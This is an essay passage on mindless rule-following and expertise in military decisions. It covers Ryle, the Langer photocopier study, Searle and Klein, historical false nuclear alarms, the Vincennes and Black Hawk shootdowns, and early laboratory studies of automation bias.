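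Ryle thought a person could act intelligently without acting slowly or reasoning before each step. His example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind, who may not stop to deliberate but tests his footing and is ready for emergencies. A man who walks along a pavement by habit may move his legs just as well while the surface is sound, but he is not ready for a hole in it.

Ryle also rejected the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person first consults a rule. People can consult a rule well or badly, because they have to choose the right one and see how it applies to the case. If doing that intelligently meant first consulting a second rule, consulting the second would require a third, and so on, and they would never act.

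An army cannot fully cure mindless execution by adding a rule about when to apply its rules, because an officer can apply the new rule just as mindlessly. An extra rule can still be useful. If officers must check the date on every list of protected sites, even the least attentive will catch a list that is too old. But such rules only catch errors that their writers foresaw, and no writer can foresee every error.

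### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, looked for the same inattention in ordinary life, rather than in puzzles or parade-ground movements. They called behaviour mindless if it looks thoughtful while the person ignores the details that matter. The person recognises the general shape of a situation and follows a script that has worked before.

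An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

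| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60 | 93 | 94 |
| Large favour | 24 | 24 | 42 |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which they agree to a favour when given a reason, without taking in what the reason was. Large favours took more effort, so people listened to the reason, and an empty one no longer helped.

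In a second experiment, the researchers posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 Manhattan doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. When the covering letter had a form that the researchers thought familiar, such as a signed polite request, 55 per cent of the doctors returned the questionnaire. When the form was unusual, such as a signed demand, 32 per cent did. Among the other recipients, 20 per cent replied to the familiar form and 37 per cent to the unusual one. The researchers suggested afterwards that these people were used to a different kind of letter. This is possible, but it would need a separate test because they proposed it after seeing the results.

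The photocopier result is famous but statistically weak. When the request was small, 14 of 15 people agreed if given an empty reason and 9 of 15 if given none (93 against 60 per cent). *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, puts the standard error of this 33-point difference, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, at 14 percentage points. That is just small enough for the difference to count as statistically significant. The evidence that an empty reason works better for small favours than for large ones is weaker still, because the estimated effect is also 33 points but its standard error is 19.

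Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, challenged this interpretation. Her experimenters made similar requests at copying machines but gave reasons of varying quality. People agreed less often when they heard "because I don't want to wait" than when they heard "because I feel really sick", so they had evidently listened to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original pattern. Folkes did not repeat the first experiment exactly, and Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Their position is reasonable, but much weaker than the popular version of the result, in which any reason will do.

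People may therefore let an empty reason pass and still notice a bad one. The role of effort matters more for military approvals. In the experiment, the people who paid attention were those who would have to wait longer themselves. For an officer, approving a request to fire may take less effort than any other response, so he may not pay attention even though the stakes are high.

### Searle's memorised rulebook

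Armies often require officers to know important rules by heart, which is easy to mistake for understanding them. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle gave a reason to separate the two when he argued that running a program cannot by itself give a computer an understanding of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his argument and the replies to it. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in answer to those that come in. The man's answers are so good that people outside think he speaks Chinese.

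Many critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, understands Chinese. Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the data, does all the work in his head, and leaves the room. The man is now the entire system, and he still does not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

A simpler case is the chess program that the mathematician Alan Turing described on paper in 1948. A person could carry it out step by step without knowing how to play chess, or even that the instructions were for a game. If he memorised the instructions, he could produce moves without looking anything up, but it would be odd to say that memorising them had taught him what a threat to the king is.

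Searle's reply shows that moving a rule from a page into someone's memory does not add understanding. In the orchard example, officer D has memorised the rule that B reads from a card, but knows no more about its purpose than B does. The comparison has limits, because D knows what a school and a shell are and would need only to think about the rule to understand its purpose. Searle's man cannot connect his symbols to anything, so even years of thinking about them would not help him understand them.

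Several critics deny that memorising the rules settles the question about computers. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block argue that the result would resemble two people in one head, only one of whom understands Chinese. John Haugeland calls the man a mere implementer, whose own ignorance is no evidence about the mind that his calculations might produce. Jack Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve the equations for catching a cricket ball without the person being aware of it. These are serious objections to Searle's conclusion, but they place the understanding outside the man's conscious knowledge, and an army would hold the man responsible for an order.

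Some critics go further and argue that we should judge the man's understanding by his behaviour, since we credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do. This is a harder challenge for anyone assessing officers, because an assessor can learn about an officer's mind only through his answers and actions. The assessor can, however, ask about cases that the memorised rule does not cover.

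### Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied operators of industrial plants, gave a fuller account of how practised people work in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), which distinguished three levels of control. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, like steering a car along a straight road. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule to it. In knowledge-based behaviour, no stored rule seems to fit, so the person has to work out a plan from the goal and their idea of how things work.

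The same instrument can serve all three levels. Rasmussen's example was a meter that shows the flow of liquid through a pipe. An operator who adjusts a valve to keep the needle at a set point is using the meter at the skill level. If the needle stands above zero with the valve shut, the operator follows a familiar rule and recalibrates the meter. If the reading is still odd after that, the operator can no longer treat it as a cue for a standard action and has to reason about what could be causing it, perhaps a leak.

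The British psychologist James Reason matched typical errors to these levels in *Human Error* (1990). At the skill level, people intend the right action but carry out a different one (a slip) or forget a step (a lapse). A gunner with a new weapon, for example, may reach for where the safety catch was on the old one. At the rule level, people apply a bad rule, or a good rule in the wrong situation. At the knowledge level, they reason from an incomplete or mistaken picture, or have more to keep in mind than they can manage.

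Mindless execution is mostly an error at the rule level. Luchins's students had a good rule and applied it to jar problems it did not fit. A commander taken in by the feigned withdrawal in Clausewitz's example makes the same mistake. Rasmussen observed that people acting on a rule often do not have its goal explicitly in mind, because the situation itself triggers the rule. So a commander may know the rule by heart and still be unprepared for a case where following it defeats its purpose.

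The remedy depends on the type of error. More repetition should help the gunner with the new safety catch. It may not help the commander who misreads a withdrawal, and could make him worse if it strengthens his first reaction. Errors are not easy to classify under Rasmussen's scheme, because people move between levels within a single task and an observer may see the same action at any level.

### The case for acting without deliberation

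Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, had argued since the 1960s that formal rules could not capture human thought. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980) for the US Air Force, which paid for the research. They wrote in the abstract, which Xray Delta's *Dreyfus Model* quotes, that a student who becomes skilled "depends less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience". An army could draw a very different conclusion from Luchins's results, that good officers always stop and think.

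The stages are novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery, and one mental activity changes at each step. A novice applies rules to features that an instructor has defined without reference to any situation, such as a reading on a dial. A competent performer also recognises features that only experience of real situations can teach. A proficient performer sees the situation as a whole rather than as a list of parts. An expert sees what to do without working it out. In moments of mastery, the person is too absorbed in the task to monitor their own performance.

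On this view, following rules step by step is what beginners do, and an army that made its best officers justify every decision from the manual would make them worse. The model is based on descriptions of how people acquire skills, so it is plausible but not well tested. It also leaves a practical difficulty, because an expert who acts at once without consulting a rule looks very much like officer D, who approves by habit.

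In research for the US Army, published in 1986, the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. They examined 156 points at which a commander could have chosen between courses of action, and found signs that he had compared options side by side at fewer than 12 per cent. Most of the time the commander recognised the kind of fire and knew what to do.

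Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making, and in 1989 he presented it to army officers in the journal *Military Review*. In his model, a commander who recognises a situation as typical knows which cues matter, what he can achieve, what to expect next and which action usually works. If he has time, he imagines carrying out that action and adjusts it if he foresees a problem. If he cannot fix the problem, he turns to the next action that comes to mind. He reassesses the situation when events do not match his expectations.

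In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a house with what seemed a small kitchen fire. The fire did not respond to water as he expected, and the living room was strangely quiet and too hot for such a small fire. He ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant could not explain his decision at the time and put it down to a sixth sense. He had noticed, without deliberating, that something was wrong, which officer D would not have done.

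Interviews are imperfect evidence because people remember successful hunches better than failed ones and may tidy up their reasoning afterwards. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long been sceptical of expert judgment, agreed in a joint paper in 2009 that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had the chance to learn through practice and feedback. A fire commander often sees within minutes whether water is working, but an officer who approves artillery fire on a distant target may never find out who was there. The officer will become quick and confident with repetition, though he may learn very little from it.

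### Three tests for telling expertise from habit

Assessors can better distinguish an expert from an officer who executes rules mindlessly by watching how the officer responds when a rule stops fitting. Speed and deliberation do not separate the two. The lieutenant was fast and right, and some of Luchins's students worked for the full time allowed and still failed. The experiments and arguments suggest three things to look for in the officer's response.

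An officer should notice when a rule does not apply. The 28-76-3 problem tests this, because it looks like the practice problems but the rule they taught does not solve it. A military version would mix planted errors with ordinary cases, so that an officer could not pass by objecting to everything. If two of twenty requests for fire were unsound, an officer who queried all twenty would catch both errors but delay eighteen legitimate requests. An expert should catch both and let most of the others through.

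An officer should also change course when a relevant fact changes. Assessors can test this with two versions of a case that differ in one detail, much as Folkes changed only the reason that people heard at the copier. The decision should change if the school near the orchard is two kilometres away instead of 200 metres, but not if only the school's name is different. Assessors should preferably introduce the change after the officer has begun to act, because noticing a problem and altering a plan are different abilities, and someone may remark that a fire is not responding to water but keep spraying it.

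Finally, the officer should be able to state the rule's purpose. If he has practised with the same few exceptions, he may have simply learned a longer rule, which he also follows by rote. Knowing the purpose would guide him in a case that nobody has rehearsed. But he can memorise a statement of purpose too, as Searle's man could memorise any answer in the book. A stricter test would be to have him invent a case in which following the rule's wording would defeat its aim. He should be asked about the rule, not about how he reached his decision. Klein's lieutenant could not have named the cue that alarmed him, but he could certainly have explained why crews leave a building that may collapse.

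Work on technical jobs in the US Air Force supports a similar conclusion. *Implications of Cognitive Psychology for Measuring Job Performance* recommends measuring people's strategies and mental models of the equipment as well as their knowledge of the procedure. A written exam on the manual tests only knowledge of the procedure, so the man in Searle's Chinese room would get full marks without understanding the equipment.

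For battle drills, the tests are better suited to the platoon leader who chooses the drill than to the riflemen who carry it out. The time allowed also matters. Luchins found that people in a hurry clung to a familiar method, so an officer who passes all three tests with ten minutes for each case may still fail them with one minute.

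## Warning centres, warships and fighter pilots, 1979–1994

In several episodes between 1979 and 1994, officers had only minutes to decide whether to trust a screen, a colleague or a written rule. The false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983 caused no deaths, but two mistaken shootdowns, in 1988 and 1994, killed 316 people.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States watched for a Soviet missile attack with satellites, which detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars, which detected the missiles themselves some minutes later. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including the Pentagon's and that of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers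 could compare NORAD's analysis with the original data.

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system after the alarms of June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference for judging a warning. Duty officers held the lowest level, and more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined the second. The highest would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 of the lowest-level conferences on possible threats to North America, as well as 3,703 routine ones. Only four alarms reached the second level. An officer who had answered "no attack" all 147 times without looking would have been right every time, like officers B and D on most nights.

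On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a mass raid because somebody had fed simulated data into them by mistake. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, an official's call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to ring President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The date of the call to Brzezinski is doubtful, because Sagan puts the November alarm in the morning, and a call at 3 a.m. would fit the next incident better.

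At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Under the standing instruction, the duty officer had to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. The duty controller sent the crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines, while others in the command post rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared and the crews shut down their engines. Then it showed land-based missiles, and after another pause the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles.

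The cause was a faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The circuit changed some zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers concluded this because the direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The last two clues were a matter of luck, because the circuit happened to fail erratically. A fault that sent the same plausible attack to every post would have left only the sensor feeds as evidence against it. The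 simulated raid of November 1979 was probably closer to that kind of fault.

The duty controller followed the instruction and the command post checked the warning, much like officer A in the orchard example. The instruction was fairly safe to follow on thin evidence, because starting an engine is easy to reverse and bombers that waited for certainty might not have escaped a real attack. Hart and Goldwater call the alert prudent for this reason, and stress that launching a nuclear attack would have taken many more decisions by senior leaders.

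One procedure did continue after it was no longer needed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a second-level conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This automatically started other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the system showed the false attack again, and bomber crews again started their engines. Afterwards Strategic Air Command changed its instructions to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to make the comparison that had exposed the error, checking NORAD's data against the direct feeds before he alerted the force.

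Hart and Goldwater were less sure that the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began with stray signals. They noticed confusion after the officers had decided that the data were false, and they doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), government auditors at GAO blamed management and found that NORAD had tried to adapt inadequate computers to the job. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were still happening and that NORAD's computers did not process data in the same way as those of other commands. This difference weakens one of the cross-checks used in 1980, because two posts might see different things even when nothing was broken.

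### Stanislav Petrov's report

A Soviet officer faced a similar warning three years later, with less to check it against. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the new Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov phoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

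Most of what is known about Petrov's instructions comes from interviews he gave years later. He told the BBC in 2013 that the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readings. It set no limit on how long he could think, though every second he took would have left the leadership less time to respond. His job was to judge the warning and pass it up the chain of command, and he had no missiles under his control. He said nobody would have criticised him for reporting an attack.

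Petrov gave several reasons for not doing so. He had learned to expect an American first strike to be massive, so five missiles made no sense to him as the start of a war. The system was new and he did not fully trust it. Operators who watched the satellite's pictures had seen no missiles, although under the protocol they were only a supporting service. The ground radars had detected nothing either, but this was weak evidence at first, since missiles from America would not have come within their range for some minutes. Petrov admitted that he was never certain, and put his chances of being right at about even.

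Some accounts say that he had helped write the duty officer's instructions. This is plausible, because he normally worked as an analyst on the system's algorithms and only occasionally served as duty officer. But no public copy of the instructions seems to exist, so it is impossible to check his part in writing them or his account of what they required. If he did help write them, he was unusually well placed to know the assumptions behind them, including that the satellites worked.

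Petrov's first reason, that a real attack would be large, was also a rule, and it was as easy to exploit as Clausewitz's rule about an enemy who hitches up his guns. An American planner who knew of it could have started with five missiles. Petrov's judgment was better than the rule alone because he had other reasons for the same conclusion and knew where the new system was weak.

He certainly kept a false report of an attack out of a chain of command that had very little time to correct it. The popular claim that he saved the world also assumes that his superiors would have launched missiles on his word. They might have, in a tense month when a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, but they could also have waited to see whether radar confirmed the attack.

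Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep the duty log during the alarm. He explained that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers, displays and missiles, had recorded its sensor data on tape, so the US Navy's investigators could compare the data with what the crew had said. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) makes this comparison almost minute by minute.

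The published version leaves out most of the rules of engagement, but it states that a captain's primary responsibility was to defend his ship from attack or the threat of imminent attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, and the Navy had since told captains they did not have to wait to be fired on. On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks in the command centre.

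Iran Air 655 took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The table covers the next seven minutes. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship. The account from the ship's crew combines their reports at the time with what they later told investigators.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
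|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New aircraft at 47 miles, transponder code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still code 6760 | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that an Iranian F-14 is approaching |
| 10:22 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Some later recall that it had begun to descend |
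| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet when the first missile leaves | Several recall about 7,800 feet and descending |

Aegis recorded a steady climb from take-off until the missiles hit at 13,500 feet. It also recorded only one code from the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radio signals with a code to help others identify the aircraft. That code, 6760, was in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The operator thought he had seen code 1100 in Mode II, which is military. The Navy associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

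He had probably seen a real signal from another aircraft. He was reading transponders with a separate device that the operator had to aim at a particular distance. He selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas and left the device aimed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered. From then on, the air defence officers believed they were dealing with an F-14, although the code never appeared again.

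The crew had chances to correct the mistake. At about 10:21 an officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. The operator who reported the military code had looked at the airline timetable in the room. But Rogers's main display was set to the gunboats, and the large screens could not show an aircraft's altitude. Anyone who wanted the altitude had to read it from a smaller display at his own console.

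The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had one of these displays directly in front of him but did not use it to check the reports that the aircraft was descending. He told investigators that he had relied on people he knew to be reliable. Rogers in turn relied on him. Both had reasons for trusting an experienced team while the ship was in combat, but as a result one mistaken report could pass through two senior officers without anybody comparing it with the data.

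The loudest of these reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who gave updates whenever there was a gap on the ship's voice circuit and was reportedly yelling by the end. His display must have shown a climb while he was reporting a descent. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty asked for advice suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a certain event unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a battle in April.

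Fogarty does not treat this as proven. The petty officer may instead have confused altitude with distance, which was falling, or read out distances that others took for altitudes. Three other people supported his report, but investigators could not establish that they had reached the same conclusion independently. One crew member also misremembered the aircraft as being at 7,800 feet, a height it passed 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling into the sea.

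The crew's version spread quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with the first public statements of Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the air corridor, but it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

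### Warnings that nobody answered

The regional commander agreed that Rogers could engage but told him to warn the aircraft first. The Vincennes warned it repeatedly, on both a military and a civilian distress frequency, and the lack of an answer became one of the main reasons to fire. But silence was poor evidence of hostility, because an airline pilot who was not listening would not have answered either. Fogarty thought the crew of Flight 655 were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian frequency. Some of the warnings were addressed to an "Iranian fighter". Others gave a course, speed and position, but Fogarty judged that these did not make it clear to pilots which aircraft the ship meant.

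The crew issued warnings as instructed, but these did little to protect the airliner. The commander presumably wanted to give an innocent aircraft the chance to identify itself or turn away. Experience may also have misled the Navy about what it meant when an aircraft did not reply. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

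Two men on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, took the same aircraft for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They said they told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. Their captain judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. This comes close to the test of whether a careful colleague with the same information would have decided differently, but the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes.

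Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, and censured the air-defence adviser for failing to check it. Crowe had the censure withdrawn. He argued that even if nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, it would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In his view, the default label mattered more than any misreading, because an approaching aircraft had to prove within minutes that it was harmless.

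Crowe's argument is reasonable about the label but less convincing about altitude. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, then held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. He was still weighing evidence, so a correct report of a steady climb might have affected his decision. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data.

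Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the investigation faulted the operators, not Aegis. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed but recommended changes to the design, including an option to show altitude on the large screens and a transponder reader that would automatically follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the displays to separate vital information from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, nobody faced disciplinary action.

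### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Some recent work describes the shootdown as a case of people overruling a machine that was right. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. In a 2026 article that cites the brief, Kahn and colleagues add that the crew rejected a correct identification, and they use the case as their example of harmful algorithm aversion.

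Fogarty's investigation supports only part of this. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. But the published findings do not show that the system identified it as an airliner. One operator first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14. The radar could not show an aircraft's size. The aircraft's Mode III code, 6760, was consistent with an airliner, but military aircraft could send Mode III codes too. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this still required human judgment.

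The 2024 brief's comparison of missile systems fits Crowe's account. Under manual identification on Aegis, the user assigns an identity to each aircraft. The brief also describes an automatic setting that assigns identities such as friend, unknown and hostile, none of which would fit a neutral airliner well.

On 3 July, the crew misread or did not look at accurate data, and the people who made the decisive errors relied too much on one another. This was not algorithm aversion, because the crew had no automated identification to reject. It was not automation bias in the usual sense either, although the mistaken F-14 report began with an operator who trusted a reading from a device he had left aimed at the wrong place. Putting the altitude on the screen the captain was watching might have helped, but it is not obvious that teaching the crew to trust algorithms more would have.

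### The Black Hawks and practical drift

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. American, British, French and Turkish forces were protecting the Kurds there and enforcing a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft. Scott Snook, an army officer who taught at West Point, set out to explain in *Friendly Fire* (2000) how this could happen in clear weather, with a radar aircraft overhead to control air traffic.

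The written rules should have kept the two groups from confusing each other. Fighters had to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. Aircraft crossing into the zone had to switch to a different transponder code and to the radio frequency that the fighters used.

Over time, army helicopter crews had come to work differently. They had permission to make short trips to a town just inside Iraq before the fighters arrived, and on 14 April they continued much deeper into the zone. They kept the same transponder code on both sides of the border, and nobody had made them change it. They also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone. Earlier in the flight, the radar aircraft's crew had labelled the helicopters as friendly on their screens, but did not warn the fighter pilots.

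The fighter pilots found two slow aircraft where they expected none. The radar aircraft's controller knew of no friendly traffic there. The helicopters did not send the right code for the zone, and when the lead pilot checked a second, encrypted code, he got a friendly reply for only a moment. He then flew past at several hundred knots and saw dark green helicopters. Their external fuel tanks made them look more like the Soviet-built Hinds that Iraq flew, and he called them Hinds. His wingman made his own pass and reported seeing two helicopters, which the lead pilot took as agreement that they were Hinds. Each pilot then shot one down.

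Snook calls the underlying process practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for a whole operation, usually with the worst case in mind. On most days the units hardly depend on one another, so some of the rules take up time and seem to achieve nothing. Each unit finds a way of working that suits its own task. Newcomers learn it from their colleagues, and since nothing goes wrong, it comes to seem like the proper way. When the units do have to depend on one another, each assumes that the others are following the written rules.

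The fighter pilots' reasoning illustrates the last step. Under the written rules, an aircraft already in the zone with the wrong code was unlikely to be friendly. The pilots were misled because they trusted those rules, which did not describe what people actually did. The helicopter crews had little reason to think their habits dangerous after so many safe flights.

The crews' practical drift differed from methodism because they had abandoned the standing method, for sensible local reasons. But their new habit became as automatic as the old rule would have been. Telling them to use more initiative would have made things worse. They needed either to return to the written procedure or to have the operation's planners change it and tell everyone, because a code works only if its senders and readers agree on it.

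Snook's account better explains why the helicopters looked suspicious than why two pilots misidentified them at close range. The pilots made the required visual check, but they did it quickly, expecting an enemy, and thought they saw one, which resembles scenario fulfilment on the Vincennes. A shared failure is also hard to punish, and the Air Force court-martialled only one officer, a member of the radar aircraft's crew, who was acquitted.

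### Whether to trust the instrument or the rule

No single policy would have worked in all of these incidents. The table shows what would probably have happened under two simple policies, going by the instruments and following the written procedure.

| Incident | Going by the instruments | Following the written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | NORAD's feed shows an attack, the sensors show none | Bombers start their engines, as they did |
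| Petrov | He reports an attack | He reports an attack, if his account of the protocol is right |
| Vincennes | The captain sees a climb and may hold fire | He warns the aircraft and may still fire |
| Black Hawks | The codes give no clear answer | The helicopters arrive after the fighters and send the right code |

An army that learned only from Petrov would encourage officers to doubt their screens and deviate from their instructions. But disregarding the instruments contributed to 290 deaths in the Vincennes case, and departing from the written rules contributed to 26 over Iraq. Petrov is also unrepresentative of officers who overrule a warning, because he became famous for being right. His reasons would have been just as good if the missiles had been real, and the result would have been a disaster.

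The incidents differ in how independent the available checks were. In 1980 the command posts could compare NORAD's messages with data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Petrov had operators looking at the satellite's pictures, though he could not yet learn much from the radars. On the Vincennes, several people agreed that the aircraft was descending, but they were listening to the same voice circuit and expecting the same attack. Over Iraq, the wingman had already heard his leader identify the helicopters. In both shootdowns, officers treated agreement as confirmation, although the second person might only have been repeating the first.

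An independent check also has to be quick enough to use. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes could have read the altitude display at a glance, and he had more than a minute and a half to do so between his first clear chance and the launch.

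## Automation bias in the laboratory, 1990–2016

From about 1990, psychologists used simulators to present the same events to people with and without a computer aid, and counted their mistakes. Such a comparison is impossible for the Vincennes shootdown, which nobody can replay without the Aegis displays to see whether the crew would have done better. The psychologists tested pilots and students, and occasionally used military tasks. One result was the concept of automation bias.

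### How the concept formed

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had people identify aircraft and decide what to do about them in a simulated air-defence task. Some participants saw the aid's identification of the aircraft, some saw the action it recommended, and some saw both. Everyone benefited when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, it did more harm to people who had seen only a recommendation. In the orchard example, this is the difference between a screen that displays "no listed site within 500 metres" and one that displays "approve". An officer can compare the first message with a map, but she has little to compare if she sees only "approve".

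Two years later, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani tested pilots in a simulator that showed signs of an engine fire. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), an electronic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine, and 75 per cent of the pilots who used it did so, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes the choice less starkly, as a decision about which of two engines was more damaged. If the signs were mixed, some pilots may have had defensible reasons for their choice, but that would not explain the gap between the groups.

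Mosier and Linda Skitka, a social psychologist, developed the concept in a 1996 chapter, *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*. They drew on research on heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to decide without weighing everything. These shortcuts usually work, but they also produce predictable errors. They proposed that a computer's output can become such a shortcut. In a later paper with colleagues, they defined automation bias as errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

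This claim is stronger than saying that people make mistakes when a computer misleads them. It implies that they would have noticed the problem without the computer, but the checklist experiment could not show this for omission errors.

### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested the claim with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. The main task was to use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. The students also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. They faced 100 of these events in all.

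Half of the students had an aid that announced each event and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and said the gauges and map were always right. The aid worked properly on 88 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table uses the averages in Skitka's report to NASA, the American space agency, which paid for the research.

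| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 without an alert | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The second row is the best evidence for automation bias. Both groups saw the same six events on the same gauges and map, and neither received an alert. Students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the events, compared with 59 per cent for students with one. Commission errors were even more common. Only one student with the aid rejected all six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed every one.

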